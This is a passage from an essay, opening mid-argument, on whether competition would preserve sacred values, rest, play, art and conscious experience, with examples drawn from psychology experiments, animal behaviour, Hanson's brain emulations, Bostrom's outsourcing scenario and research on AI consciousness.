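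*Emotions as strategic signals* raises a more theoretical objection. It traces Frank's theory to the philosopher David Gauthier's idea of "constrained maximization". Gauthier held that it is rational to keep bargains with people who are disposed to keep theirs, even when breaking one would be advantageous. Critics reply that a rational agent still has every reason to cheat when the chance comes.

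Selection can favor the owner's angry temper even if it makes him act irrationally in court, as long as people with that temper prosper overall. The objection is stronger against minds that can change their own dispositions. An owner who could switch off his anger would save $100 by doing so after the theft, and a thief who knew this would not fear him.

### Forbidden trade-offs

People with sacred values object even to considering certain exchanges. Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues studied this reaction in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), first among 127 undergraduates from political groups on campus. The students judged ordinary purchases, such as food or a house, and sales that American law forbade, such as selling votes, body organs or adoption rights. On a scale from one to seven, their outrage averaged 2.68 for the ordinary purchases and 4.48 for the forbidden sales. Libertarians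 were hardly outraged by either.

In a second experiment, 228 participants read about a hospital director who could pay $1 million for a liver transplant to save a five-year-old boy or spend the money on other hospital needs. Some read that he decided quickly, and others that he decided after long thought.

| The director's choice | Outrage if he decided quickly | Outrage if he thought for a long time |
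|---|---|---|
| Save the boy | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| Keep the money for the hospital | 5.14 | 5.71 |

A director who saved the boy after long thought thus caused far more outrage than one who saved him at once. When other participants read about a director who had only one liver for two dying boys, long thought reduced outrage from 4.37 to 3.18. Participants objected to weighing a child's life against money, not to careful thought itself.

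Outrage of this kind would give people a reason to refuse to calculate, since others punish those who do. Participants were also more willing to see the director lose his job if he had thought about the money for a long time. But a director who weighed the money in private and then announced an instant decision would get the same approval as one who never considered it. Approval therefore protects real commitment only where people can distinguish it from the appearance of commitment.

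Filling in a questionnaire also requires no sacrifice. Tetlock and colleagues caution that people who say a value is infinitely important may choose quite differently when the choice is real.

### Money and symbols in peace offers

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested sacred values in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They surveyed about 600 Israeli settlers, more than 500 Palestinian refugees and about 700 Palestinian students. Each participant considered one of several hypothetical peace deals that required their own side to give up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Some deals added money or another material benefit. In others, the opposing side made a symbolic sacrifice by giving up one of its own sacred claims.

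Among participants who held the claim sacred, extra money increased anger and support for violence. It should have made the deal more acceptable if they treated the claim as an ordinary possession. The symbolic sacrifice reduced their opposition, even though it brought them no material benefit. Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) later found a similar reaction to material incentives among the minority of Iranians who regarded their country's nuclear programme as sacred.

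People who give these answers may be unwilling to sell, or they may know that a bargainer who seems impossible to buy gets better terms. Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalled seeing such tactics continually in his years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. A survey can't easily distinguish a sacred value from a tough opening position, because both lead people to reject the money. The anger is better evidence of a real commitment, since someone holding out for more would have little reason to take offense at a higher offer in an anonymous survey.

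Researchers have since looked for stronger evidence among people who are fighting or say they would fight. Gómez and colleagues (2017) interviewed combatants on the front lines against the Islamic State in Iraq. The most committed were ready to put their sacred values ahead of their families, and they considered spiritual strength more important in war than weapons or numbers. A value that leads people to abandon their relatives carries an extreme fitness cost, so it would need a very large advantage elsewhere to survive.

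For *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, researchers scanned the brains of supporters of a radical Islamist group in Barcelona while they rated how willing they were to fight and die for various values. Regions that earlier studies had linked to calculating costs were less active for sacred values than for others. This fits the idea that people don't calculate about what they hold sacred, but those regions do many other things, so the lower activity could have another explanation. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief* adds that the researchers in this and a similar study chose participants for their extreme views, which limits how far the results apply to other people.

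Even sacred values can change. In the Barcelona study, one of those regions became active when participants saw that their peers gave different ratings, more so in those who were more open to peer influence. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* reports that information about losses could change non-religious Israelis' attitudes to their conflict with the Palestinians. The message that worked warned of a threat to democracy, another value they cared about deeply.

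### Kind and cruel commitments

The advantage in the briefcase example doesn't depend on the owner being in the right. A gangster who flies into a rage when shopkeepers refuse to pay him has the same advantage as an honest owner who flies into a rage at theft. Frank's book opens with a massacre in the feud between the Hatfields and the McCoys, two American families whose revenge only provoked more revenge.

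The logic can even favour a harsher commitment over a kinder one. A family that holds every member's life sacred and will pay any ransom attracts kidnappers. A family whose honour forbids paying will deter kidnappers who know this, but a relative they have already taken may die.

Promises select for better traits, because people choose their partners and prefer those who will treat them well. But partners only need to know how they themselves will be treated. For example, criminals who would rather go to prison than inform on each other make good partners for other criminals, however they treat everyone else.

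When both sides of a dispute are committed, neither can give way. Suppose two groups dispute a valley worth ten units. If both are willing to bargain, they split it and each gains five. If only one holds the valley sacred, that group takes all of it. If both hold it sacred, they fight, and each ends up 15 units worse off on average.

If groups meet at random and the more successful way of dealing with disputes spreads, sacred claims become more common until a quarter of all groups make them. At that point, groups that make sacred claims and groups that don't both gain 3.75 units on average, compared with five if no group held any valley sacred. When two committed groups fight, each would lose less by giving way, but neither can give way without losing the commitment that frightened its other opponents.

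*What Sustains Wars* illustrates such a deadlock with statements from both sides of the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. In 2009 the leader of Palestinian Islamic Jihad said he would never accept the existence of Israel, and in 2023 Israel's finance minister denied that a Palestinian nation existed. The paper warns that business-like negotiation would probably fail in such conflicts, and that paying people to give up extremism could backfire. *Why does Existential Threat Promote Intergroup Violence?* reports research in which young Israeli Jews' support for violence had more to do with justice than with practical benefit. People with that motive may keep fighting even when they have little chance of success.

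Commitment also protects a good only against certain dangers. Suppose two villages each own a forest. One holds its forest sacred and will fight anyone who cuts down a tree, so its neighbours leave the forest alone. The other clears its forest, plants wheat and can feed more children. The first village's threat keeps out loggers, but it doesn't stop the second village from growing faster on its own land. A vow to care for wild animals that nobody wants to take has even less competitive value, since it neither deters enemies nor reassures allies, except where it helps to bind a religious group together.

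### When binding agreements are cheap

Anger is useful to the owner of the briefcase because he has no other way to commit himself to suing. Suppose he could sign an unbreakable contract to forfeit $150 if he let a theft go. After a theft, he would lose $350 by doing nothing and $300 by going to court, so even a calculating owner would go to court. Thieves who knew about the contract would stay away. He could also exempt cases in which suing would be foolish, such as a theft by a child, whereas a hot temper may lead him into fights over insults and parking spaces.

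Emotional commitment would then be at risk of being outcompeted, because a rival could substitute good contracts for it and get the same deterrence without the feuds. As checking became easier, the share of reliable partners in Frank's example would also approach 100%, but people who kept their word only because a contract forced them to would pass the check as easily as people with a conscience.

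Making binding contracts easy would not necessarily bring peace. In Schelling's world of binding oaths, each side wants to commit first, and if both commit to conflicting demands at the same moment, neither can back down. They would do better with conditional promises, such as an offer to accept half of a disputed valley if the other side does too.

A defender of sacred values can reply that an unconditional commitment may still be the easiest kind to maintain. A contract has to cover cases that nobody has thought of, and it needs an enforcer, who may take a bribe, like the third person in Schelling's bet. A person who can't bring herself to break a promise needs no enforcer. Opponents can also exploit exceptions. If a group will give up its shrine for $1 billion, a rival knows how much to offer, or how much damage to threaten. Finally, an unconditional commitment is easier to check, because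 a single exception disproves it.

Schelling described one possible answer to the problem of bribes, which is to have institutions that specialise in holding other people to their commitments and whose business depends on a reputation for never renegotiating. Whether they would be cheaper than an emotion depends on their fees and on how often the emotion leads to disaster. Suppose such an institution charges $10 a year, while a hot temper is free but sometimes starts a feud that costs $1,000. With one feud every 50 years, the temper costs $20 a year on average, which is more than the institution's fee, but with one every 200 years it costs only $5.

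Even then, competition would favour the unconditional commitments that deter enemies and reassure allies with the least sacrifice. For example, "never forgive a theft" is as simple a rule as "never abandon a dying stranger", but it leaves more resources for growth.

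## Leisure, play and art

People value rest, games and music for their own sake, but each also has practical uses. A rested person works better, a young animal that plays may learn something, and a fine singer may win a mate or a patron. Competition would preserve whichever part of each activity brings these advantages with the fewest resources, but it is unclear how much of the activity would remain.

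### How much rest pays for itself

During the First World War the British government suspended its limits on working hours in munitions factories, and men commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week. A committee on the workers' health sent investigators to record hours and output. Pencavel (2014) reanalysed their figures in *The Productivity of Working Hours*. His main data are 122 weekly averages for four groups of workers, most of them women. Their factory paid most workers by the piece, so its wage records are a good measure of their output.

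Output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 hours a week. Beyond that, each extra hour added less, and output stopped rising at about 63 hours. If the output added by each extra hour falls steadily between those two points, as in Pencavel's equation, the totals are roughly as follows.

| Hours worked in a week | Output, measured in hours of work at the normal pace |
|---|---|
| 40 | 40 |
| 49 | 49 |
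| 56 | 54 |
| 63 | 56 |
| 70 | 54 |

A week with Sunday work also produced about 10% less than a week with the same total hours but no Sunday work. Pencavel estimates that six eight-hour days produced slightly more than seven ten-hour days.

An employer who cared only about output would therefore have spared these workers the 70-hour week and given them Sundays off, but would not have cut their week to 40 hours. A rival who worked 63 hours would produce about 40% more than someone who worked 40. With eight hours of sleep a night, the rival would have 49 waking hours a week away from work, many of them taken up by meals, washing and travel.

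The true limit may be somewhat lower than 63 hours. Workers who fell ill from overwork dropped out of the data, which makes long hours look less harmful than they were. Pencavel (2016), in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, adds that a long week leaves too little time to recover before the next one, so part of the damage shows up only later. But the work was repetitive and often heavy, so people in easier jobs may be able to work longer before they tire.

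Competing employers can also be slow to discover that rest is useful. In 1893 the Salford Iron Works cut its week from 53 hours to 48 and judged the change a success, but most private employers found reasons to doubt the result, and 48 hours did not become the British norm for another 25 years. Workers also underestimate the value of rest. In *Self-Detrimental Avoidance of Rest*, Schubert and Wang (2025) gave 832 online workers in South Africa a task that required constant attention, divided into ten-minute segments. After two segments they asked the workers whether they wanted to rest during the third, then assigned nearly all of them to rest or work at random. A break raised earnings in the last two segments by 23%, enough to make up for the earnings lost during the third, but only 19% of the workers had wanted one. The last segments paid more than the earlier ones, so rest was worth more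 here than it would be in many jobs.

Schubert and Wang used a recorded relaxation exercise as the break in this experiment to keep people from doing something less restful. If competition rewards only output, it will favour whatever restores a worker fastest. An evening of cards with friends would survive only if it restored people as well as lying down for the same time.

### Workers who share one holiday

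A machine that never tires does not need even this much rest. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) considers an intermediate case, in which workers tire but can copy themselves. These workers, or "ems", are scanned human brains running on computers. Hanson assumed they would arrive before other kinds of AI could do most human work, which now looks unlikely, but his reasoning applies to any mind that needs rest and can copy itself.

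Since an employer can copy a good worker thousands of times, wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running an em (a brain emulation). In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson expects most ems to be copies of the best few hundred humans. They would tend to be workaholics, working perhaps 12 hours of each day they experience.

Ems would inherit human fatigue. Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), quotes Hanson's figures for people today: performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by 1% for each minute of rest, so breaks should take up about a tenth of the working day. But employers could avoid most other rest by copying ems. They could save a copy of a surgeon who has just slept well, run it until it tires, delete it and start again from the saved copy. Or an em could relax for 16 hours and then make 1,000 copies, each of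 which works for a day and then ends. Every copy would remember a life full of leisure, but each day of work would require less than a minute of it.

Hanson calls such temporary copies "spurs" and expects them to do most of the work, at a half or a third of what longer-lived workers would require. But whatever a spur learns is lost when it ends, so jobs that depend on experience would still need longer-lived workers, who therefore have to rest.

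*Technology will destroy human nature* argues that minds freed from the conditions that made human traits useful could lose those traits, much as RNA lost most of its length in another of Spiegelman's experiments. The RNA came from a virus, but in the laboratory it no longer had to infect anything or build a protective coat. After 74 generations it had shrunk from 4,500 units to 220, because shorter molecules copied themselves faster. The comparison is too strong for ems, since selection rewarded the RNA only for copying itself, while an em must also be good at a job. Em salespeople, for example, would stay sociable if that helped them sell.

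Hanson doubts that anyone could remove large parts of a human mind without breaking it, and thinks it more likely that ems would lose some of their inclination towards art, sex or parenting. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander fears that small changes would be enough, because a simulated stimulant that acted on only one part of the brain could keep a worker's thoughts from ever drifting from the task. They disagree less about what competition would do than about how bad it would be. In Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson objects that Alexander doesn't accept greater numbers, comfort and lifespan as enough to make up for the values that would be lost.

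### Play and curiosity

In several social mammals, including wolves and meerkats, play takes up to 18% of an infant's day and 10% of a juvenile's, according to *Sex-Specific Variation of Social Play in Wild Immature Tibetan Macaques, Macaca thibetana*. It uses energy and makes injury and predation more likely. *The Association Between Play Fighting and Information Gathering during Subsequent Contests* infers that play must have some benefit that outweighs these disadvantages. Play may train the muscles and nerves, or it may prepare an animal for situations it could not otherwise practise, such as losing its balance in a fight.

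On this view play is a form of exploration, which is worthwhile only if an animal has enough time left to benefit from what it finds. Suppose an animal gathers ten units of food a day, and can instead spend a day trying something new. If it has a 1% chance of finding a method that yields 12 units a day for the rest of its life, the expected gain is 0.02 units for every day it has left. It gives up ten units to explore for a day, so exploring is worthwhile only if it has more than 500 days to live. Youth is therefore the best time to explore, especially while somebody else provides the food. This fits the suggestion, discussed in *The practicality of practice*, that play is widespread among young mammals because milk gives them a reliable supply of energy. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* notes that parrots play as adults too, perhaps because they live in varied surroundings and eat many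 kinds of food.

The evidence from wild and captive animals is suggestive but patchy. *Prenatal stress effects in a wild, long-lived primate* reports that when food is scarce, young Assamese macaques grow more slowly, play less and develop motor skills later. Playing less may have caused the delay, but so may hunger. *Play Behavior Varies with Age, Sex, and Socioecological Context* reports that young orangutans play with objects for longer at a time where tool use is common. *Chimpanzees and children are curious about social interactions* notes that more curious orangutans are also more likely to learn to solve problems. Yet *The drivers and functions of rock juggling in otters* found that otters that often juggled stones were no better at getting food out of puzzles.

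Some play may have no function. Dolphins blow nets of bubbles to catch fish, and they may also blow bubbles when there are no fish, just because the habit is usually useful. A rival that blew bubbles only when hunting would save a little energy.

A more deliberate kind of search might replace play. If the animal in the example knew where to look, and this raised its chance of success from 1% to 10%, exploring would be worthwhile with only 50 days left, and a discovery would take about a tenth as many tries. Minds that can copy what they learn would need far fewer tries still, because one explorer could teach a million others. Hanson expects ems to train a single copy and then duplicate it, so childhoods would be rare.

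Deliberate search needs some measure of progress, though, and that measure may mislead. In 2011 the computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley published an experiment in which they evolved controllers for simulated robots in a maze full of dead ends. When they selected the robots that finished closest to the exit, the robots kept getting stuck behind walls, and only 3 of 40 runs succeeded. When they ignored the exit and selected robots for doing something no earlier robot had done, 39 of 40 runs succeeded. Undirected curiosity can be the better way to reach a goal, so strong selection would probably keep some of it.

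Children's play goes further than curiosity seems to require. *Not Playing by the Rules* found that four- and five-year-olds took the efficient route when they had a practical task, but made things needlessly difficult when they were playing. Setting oneself pointless problems might be good practice for solving real ones. That benefit is much more plausible for a child inventing a new game than for an adult playing a thousandth game of chess with an old friend. The adult is hardly exploring any more, and a rival could spend those hours working.

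### Why animals evolve costly ornaments

Charles Darwin noticed that a peacock's tail makes sense if peahens prefer it. A male who survives but never mates leaves no offspring, so a trait that attracts mates can spread even if, as Prospect's *Waste is good* stresses, it severely reduces the chance of survival. This doesn't explain why peahens would prefer a trait that makes males less likely to survive.

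The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed that the preference and the tail reinforce each other. Suppose some peahens like long tails. Their sons tend to inherit long tails and their daughters tend to inherit the preference, so the genes for both are often inherited together. When long-tailed sons mate more often, they also spread the preference they carry from their mothers, and long tails then attract even more mates. A tail that lowers a male's chance of surviving to breed by 20% but brings 50% more matings gives him 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times as many offspring as a plain male. In this "runaway" process, even tails that signal nothing about the male grow until the loss in survival cancels the gain in matings.

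The biologist Amotz Zahavi argued in 1975 that an ornament is attractive because it is a handicap. Suppose a long tail brings any peacock 20% more matings, but lowers a strong male's chance of survival by 5% and a weak male's by 30%. A strong male then leaves 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14 times as many offspring with the tail as without it, and a weak male only 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84 times as many. Only strong males gain from a long tail, so a peahen who chooses a long-tailed male gets a strong father for her chicks.

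In Fisher's process, an ornament persists only because mates find it attractive, while in Zahavi's it persists because it carries information about quality. The ornithologist Richard Prum, in his 2017 book *The Evolution of Beauty*, thinks biologists should assume Fisher's explanation unless they have evidence that an ornament indicates quality. One of his examples is the club-winged manakin, a small South American bird whose males make a ringing note with their wings. Their wing bones are thick and solid, while those of other birds are hollow. Females have partly acquired the same bones, though they never make the sound. Prum argues that female taste has probably made the whole species worse at flying.

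Critics answer that Prum dismisses good evidence that ornaments indicate a male's quality. Across many species, males with larger ornaments tend to live longer, as expected if only strong males can grow and maintain them. But a 2012 review of breeding studies gave Prum some support, finding that attractive fathers had attractive sons more reliably than they had healthy offspring.

A more theoretical criticism is that choosing a mate takes time and exposes a female to predators. Once tails reach the length at which long-tailed and short-tailed males leave the same number of offspring, a choosy peahen's sons do no better than anyone else's. Her search then brings no benefit to offset the time and risk, so peahens who take the nearest male gradually replace choosy ones. In later models, the preference can last if mutations spoil ornaments more often than they improve them, because a choosy peahen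 then avoids males with damaged genes for the ornament and has sons who are more attractive than average. But a preference that brings no such benefit declines as soon as acting on it reduces fitness.

Ornaments occasionally turn out to be useful. An essay on Edge, a website for writing about science, uses the psychologist Geoffrey Miller's idea that sexual selection provides "early stage funding" for nature's experiments, and suggests that feathers grown for show may have made flight possible. But selection cannot favor a trait for its future uses, so those feathers still had to help birds attract mates in the generations before they helped any to fly.

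### Can display protect art?

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that play and art will survive by advertising qualities that are otherwise hard to see, even if competition produced songs and ornaments in the past.

Many of nature's displays exist to attract mates, and minds that reproduce by copying themselves would not need mates. This would end Fisher's process but not all display. People also use art to gain status, customers and allies, and digital minds would still have to choose whom to work with.

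Audits may also be able to prove the same qualities with fewer resources, as bank statements already do for lenders. Hanson suggests that an em who wants to persuade another without revealing a secret could put a copy of each of them into a sealed "safe". The copies would discuss the secret, and only a yes or a no would leave the safe. Hanson expects ems to show off less than people do, partly because they are poorer and partly because they know each other better. Their showing off would also take fewer resources, since all the copies of one person could pay for a young copy to do something impressive and then share the credit.

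Bostrom still worries that many displays are not worth preserving. In the Pacific Northwest, Kwakiutl chiefs competed for rank at potlatches, ceremonies where they gave away large quantities of goods and sometimes destroyed them in public. Destroying blankets proved that a chief was rich, but it wasted blankets that could have kept people warm. Bostrom writes that, for all anyone knows, future displays will be more like a toad's croak than a nightingale's song.

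Qualia Computing's *An Infinite Variety of Waste* (2019) explains why the results vary so much. If a display works as a handicap, its effect depends on how much it wastes, and the form of the waste is a matter of taste. This is also a reason for hope, because if a concert hall and a bonfire of blankets prove the same wealth, a society that prefers music can have the concert hall without any extra sacrifice. But both would lose their purpose once a cheap audit could prove the wealth.

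Originality is hard for an auditor to certify. An auditor can test known skills with known questions, but the best evidence that someone can create something new is a new creation. The need for such evidence protects invention better than poetry, because an engineer who designs a better pump proves her originality as well as a poet does and can also sell the pump.

An audit also requires an em to let someone inspect its mind. Hanson expects most ems to fear mind theft, which could lead to slavery or torture, so they would hesitate to admit a rival's auditor. A brilliant improvisation shows skill without exposing how the performer's mind works. Display might therefore last longest between rivals who have no auditor they both trust, and would decline if they could agree on the design of a safe in which to run the audit.

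Measuring a team's loyalty cannot create it. Hanson predicts that ems (emulated human minds) would return to shared rituals, perhaps including group singing. If singing together makes people work better together, it gives a team a benefit that a certificate of loyalty cannot. Competition would then favour songs that a team can learn in an afternoon over string quartets that take years to master. Even those songs might disappear if employers could adjust their workers' loyalty directly.

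Finally, people who simply want to hear music would not accept a certificate in its place. They could support composers and orchestras without caring what the music proves about anyone. But like the choosy peahen, they would give up resources for the sake of a taste, and rivals who don't share that taste could put theirs into growth.

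## Conscious experience

Music is worth hearing for its own sake only to a being for whom hearing it feels like something. This felt side of mental life is called *phenomenal consciousness*, and a being has it if there is something it is like to be that being. Schwitzgebel (2026) explains it in *AI and Consciousness* with examples such as the sting of a pinch on the back of the hand. By contrast, a person's knowledge that pomegranates are red doesn't feel like anything while the person isn't thinking about pomegranates.

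If nobody felt anything, a world could still contain songs, games and hospitals, but they would be no good to anyone. Competition would not preserve experience just because it makes such things good for someone. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) point out in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness* that natural selection acts only on outward effects. Experience can survive competition only through its own effects or those of something that comes with it.

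### The mindless outsourcers

Bostrom's story of the "mindless outsourcers" begins with people who scan their brains, run the scans on computers and make many copies. Engineers then learn to isolate parts of these minds, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and are more productive, so they spread. A mind that used to do its own accounts now buys time on an arithmetic module. Next it hires a language module, and finally an executive module that scans its goals and manages its affairs. Some minds prefer to do these things themselves, like people who knit their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and lose out to minds that outsource.

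The economy may end up richer and more intricate than today's, but nobody in it would feel anything. Bostrom calls this an "uninhabited society". Most people already assume that a multinational company has no feelings of its own, only employees who do. The outsourcers' world would still contain something like these companies, but without the employees.

Outsourcing is worthwhile only if the modules can work together efficiently. Suppose a mind needs ten units of computing to do a task itself. A specialised module needs only four, but explaining the task and checking the result takes another seven, so the mind does better on its own. If a common standard cuts that overhead to two, outsourcing saves four units. Bostrom accepts that bundles of abilities about the size of a human mind might remain the most efficient, because a mathematics module may have to be tailored to the language module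 it works with, but he sees no strong reason to expect this. Human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which cannot copy their parts or exchange large amounts of data with other brains.

Even if outsourcing wins, conscious beings might remain. A hired language module might be conscious, as a hired translator is, and a network of modules might be conscious as a whole even if none of its parts were. Whether any conscious beings remain depends on which kinds of processing produce experience.

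### What experience might be for

Suppose an animal learns to avoid whatever hurt it because pain feels bad. An animal without that feeling might still pull away from a fire by reflex, but it would go back to the fire the next day. If a certain kind of processing produces experience and competitors need that processing, selection will keep both.

Experience may instead depend on a detail that competitors can replace, just as helicopters can fly without the feathers birds need. *Consciousness and AI*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, defines *biological naturalism* as the view that consciousness requires a living substrate. If this view is right, experience ends at the first step of Bostrom's story, when people move from brains to computers, and the later outsourcing has no further effect on it.

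*Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* describes epiphenomenalism, the view of some philosophers that experience is a by-product of brain activity and has no influence of its own. If they are right, the survival of experience depends on the survival of the brain activity it accompanies. Similarly, the sound of a heartbeat pumps no blood but will last as long as animals have beating hearts, though it might disappear if artificial pumps replaced them.

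The answer may also differ between kinds of experience. Fitch and colleagues report the philosopher Irina Mikhalevich's suggestion that either sensory experience or the feeling of good and bad could be an adaptation, and the other a by-product of it.

Global workspace theory is probably the most influential theory that gives experience a function. It holds that many specialised processes work unconsciously, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that broadcasts it to all of them. When a driver notices a siren, the sound becomes available at once for steering, memory and speech. Any mind with many specialised parts has to coordinate them, so a network of outsourced modules might need a workspace too. Schwitzgebel notes that in 2017 Stanislas Dehaene, the theory's leading advocate, and two colleagues argued that a few simple changes could make self-driving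 cars conscious. But a workspace is also a bottleneck, and modules that could send everything to one another directly might do better without it.

A second proposal links consciousness to a form of learning. In *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020) describe animals that can learn to associate a later event with a new combination of features, such as a black-and-yellow buzzing object with a particular smell. These animals can also build further lessons on the combination and quickly revise its value when conditions change. Birch and colleagues argue that learning in this way requires a set of capacities, including selective attention and a distinction between self and world, and that in living organisms this set is enough for consciousness. They think most vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives, and some arthropods, such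 as honeybees, probably have it.

If they are right, an animal could hardly lose experience without becoming a much worse learner. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, therefore think that selection has maintained consciousness in most animal lineages that acquired it, and that it probably disappeared only where the brain disappeared or became much simpler. But this offers little reassurance about digital minds. Birch and colleagues accept that engineers might build machines that learn just as flexibly with few or none of the hallmarks of consciousness.

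Other theories connect experience with self-modelling. Higher-order theories hold that a mental state is conscious when the mind represents itself as being in that state. Competitors would probably keep some self-model, since it helps a mind tell when it is likely to be wrong and should check its work. Humphrey (2025) argues in *Phenomenal consciousness* that felt experience evolved long after the global workspace, and that it benefits an animal by giving it a conscious self. He thinks feelings make what happens to an animal matter to it, so that it cannot easily ignore them. If he is right, a mind could have a workspace and feel nothing, and an engineer who found another way to make it protect itself would not need to give it feelings.

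| What produces experience | When it would end in Bostrom's story |
|---|---|
| Living tissue | When people move from brains to computers |
| A shared workspace | When direct links between modules replace the workspace |
| The capacities behind open-ended learning | When modules learn equally well without those capacities |
| A self-model | When neither the modules nor the network represent their own states |

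The kind of work may also matter. *What is consciousness and what it is for* associates consciousness with complex tasks, especially those that are new or demand flexibility. Jablonka and Ginsburg note that chess players learn the rules consciously but later apply them without awareness. An economy that keeps facing new problems might therefore need more conscious experience than one where work is routine. With digital minds, however, one conscious mind might solve a problem and pass the solution to a million unconscious ones.

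### Blindsight

A patient known as GY lost almost all the primary visual cortex in the left half of his brain because of a traffic accident at the age of eight. He could no longer see to his right, and as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. Yet if experimenters flash a black circle on that side during one of two short intervals and make him guess which interval, he can do far better than chance while reporting no awareness of the circle. Most researchers take this condition, called *blindsight*, as proof that people can deliberately respond to things they do not consciously see.

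The philosopher Phillips argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that blindsight patients do see, but so poorly that they are reluctant to call it seeing. Suppose an empty screen produces a signal of about two units in the visual system of the patient GY, a circle produces about four, and he reports seeing something only when the signal is above eight. He will almost always deny seeing the circle. But when he has to choose which of two intervals contained the circle, he only needs to pick the one with the stronger signal, so he will usually be right.

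Other evidence supports Phillips. *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness* reports that blindsight seems to disappear when patients can rate their experience on a four-step scale instead of answering only "seen" or "not seen". In *Seeing without Seeing?*, Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) replicated the usual findings with another patient, GR, but a further experiment suggested that GR's vision was conscious, though severely degraded.

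Michel and Lau reply in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?* with an experiment in which researchers showed GY weaker images on his good side, so that he did equally well on both sides. He still reported awareness on 43% of trials on his good side and only 3% on his blind side. He was just as willing to bet money on his blind-side answers, so general caution can't explain the difference. But his high bets on the blind side were less reliable signs that an answer was right. Phillips can answer that GY applies a stricter standard to his blind side because what he experiences there is so unlike normal sight.

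Even if blindsight is unconscious vision, it is a poor model of a successful competitor. *The nature of blindsight* (Derrien, Garric et al., 2022) describes a test in which GY had to give the opposite of the correct answer, for example "right" when an arrow pointed left. He did no better than chance, although he could do the ordinary version. Michel and Lau add that there is no evidence that patients use information from the blind side in everyday life. These failures do not prove that experience is necessary, because the injury removed a great deal of visual processing along with any experience that depended on it. An engineer might be able to supply the processing without the experience.

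### Any experience, rich experience and happy experience

Carlsmith points out that locusts, the hypothetical agents that want only to expand, would need to build spaceships and solve new problems, and would probably have to be extremely intelligent to beat their rivals. He considers it an open question whether any sufficiently sophisticated mind that models the world and itself is conscious. If so, a world of pure competition might contain an enormous amount of experience. But he also warns that two things that usually occur together tend to stop doing so when competition rewards only one of them.

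Rich and varied experience is harder to preserve than experience of some kind. Jablonka and Ginsburg list several ways in which conscious animals can differ, including the richness of their perception, the range of their feelings and how well they connect events over time. A mind that audits accounts all day has to connect figures over time but doesn't need a sense of smell. If the best auditor is copied a billion times, there will be a billion streams of experience with hardly any variety among them. Carlsmith suggests that competition might keep producing new ways of life, as ecosystems do, in which case a locust world could be more varied than people usually imagine.

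Whether pleasure would outweigh pain is a separate question. Fitch and colleagues describe one proposal, in which good and bad feelings are a common currency that lets an animal weigh thirst against fear. Such a currency only needs to rank the options. An animal that feels −5 about drinking and −10 about staying thirsty will drink, and so will one that feels +10 about drinking and +5 about staying thirsty. If feelings only ranked options, selection would not tend to make lives good or bad overall.

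But feelings also serve as alarms, and a good alarm often goes off when there is no danger. Suppose that running away uses one unit of energy, and being caught by a predator is as bad as losing 100. An animal should then run whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%. If predators cause 2% of the rustles it hears, it should run from every rustle, although 49 out of 50 will be false alarms. Jablonka and Ginsburg conclude that animals suffer more than is useful to them, and that the first conscious animals probably suffered most. They also think exploration is pleasurable in itself, because it leads to useful knowledge.

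Digital workers might avoid some pain. *Superintelligence 18*, a summary of a chapter by Bostrom, mentions that they would be free of injury, but leaves open whether happiness would make them work harder. They could still need alarms for threats and failures, and the most effective alarm might be painful.

Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that a locust world would be full of suffering. He compares it to nature, which some people find good on the whole and others do not. The theories on which experience is most likely to survive competition also make this suffering more likely. If a competitive mind cannot avoid feeling things, and pain is useful to it, competition will preserve pain too. Someone who cares most about preventing suffering might then prefer Bostrom's uninhabited society.

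### Evidence from AI systems

AI systems can already do much that people once thought only a conscious mind could do. Nobody knows whether these systems have experiences, so their abilities don't show how far competence can go without experience.

The most developed method is to take scientific theories of consciousness, work out what each would require of a machine, and look for those features in actual systems. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) summarises a 2023 report in which Butlin, Long and colleagues derived 14 such indicators. They concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barriers to building one with all the indicators. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), they present the indicators as evidence that should raise or lower confidence, not as a test that a system passes or fails. *When Should We Protect AI?*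 (2026) points out that the 2023 report also assumed that the right computations produce consciousness in any material. A biological naturalist would reject that assumption and therefore most of the evidence.

Asking AI systems whether they are conscious does not help much. *The New AI Consciousness Paper* explains that they tend to copy what humans write, including claims to be conscious, while companies instruct them to say they are not. Either answer may therefore reflect only how people built the system.

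Schwitzgebel argues that experts will not settle whether AI systems are conscious before companies have made thousands or millions of systems whose consciousness is in dispute. Under integrated information theory, one of the leading theories, some current systems are slightly conscious, while some prominent researchers think conscious AI is far off or impossible. In a 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers, 25% expected conscious AI within ten years and 70% expected it by 2100.

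If today's AI systems have no conscious experience, then much skilled work doesn't require it, and modules like those in Bostrom's story already exist. If they are conscious, experience may come so easily with intelligence that competitors could hardly avoid it.

The uncertainty also makes experience difficult to protect. People who wanted conscious minds to survive could pay them extra, but they would have to know which minds were conscious. Under Lo and Zhao's formula, the less reliably people judge this, the larger the reward has to be. If their judgments are right only half the time, unconscious minds receive the reward as often as conscious ones, and no reward is large enough to protect conscious minds.

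## Costly religious communities

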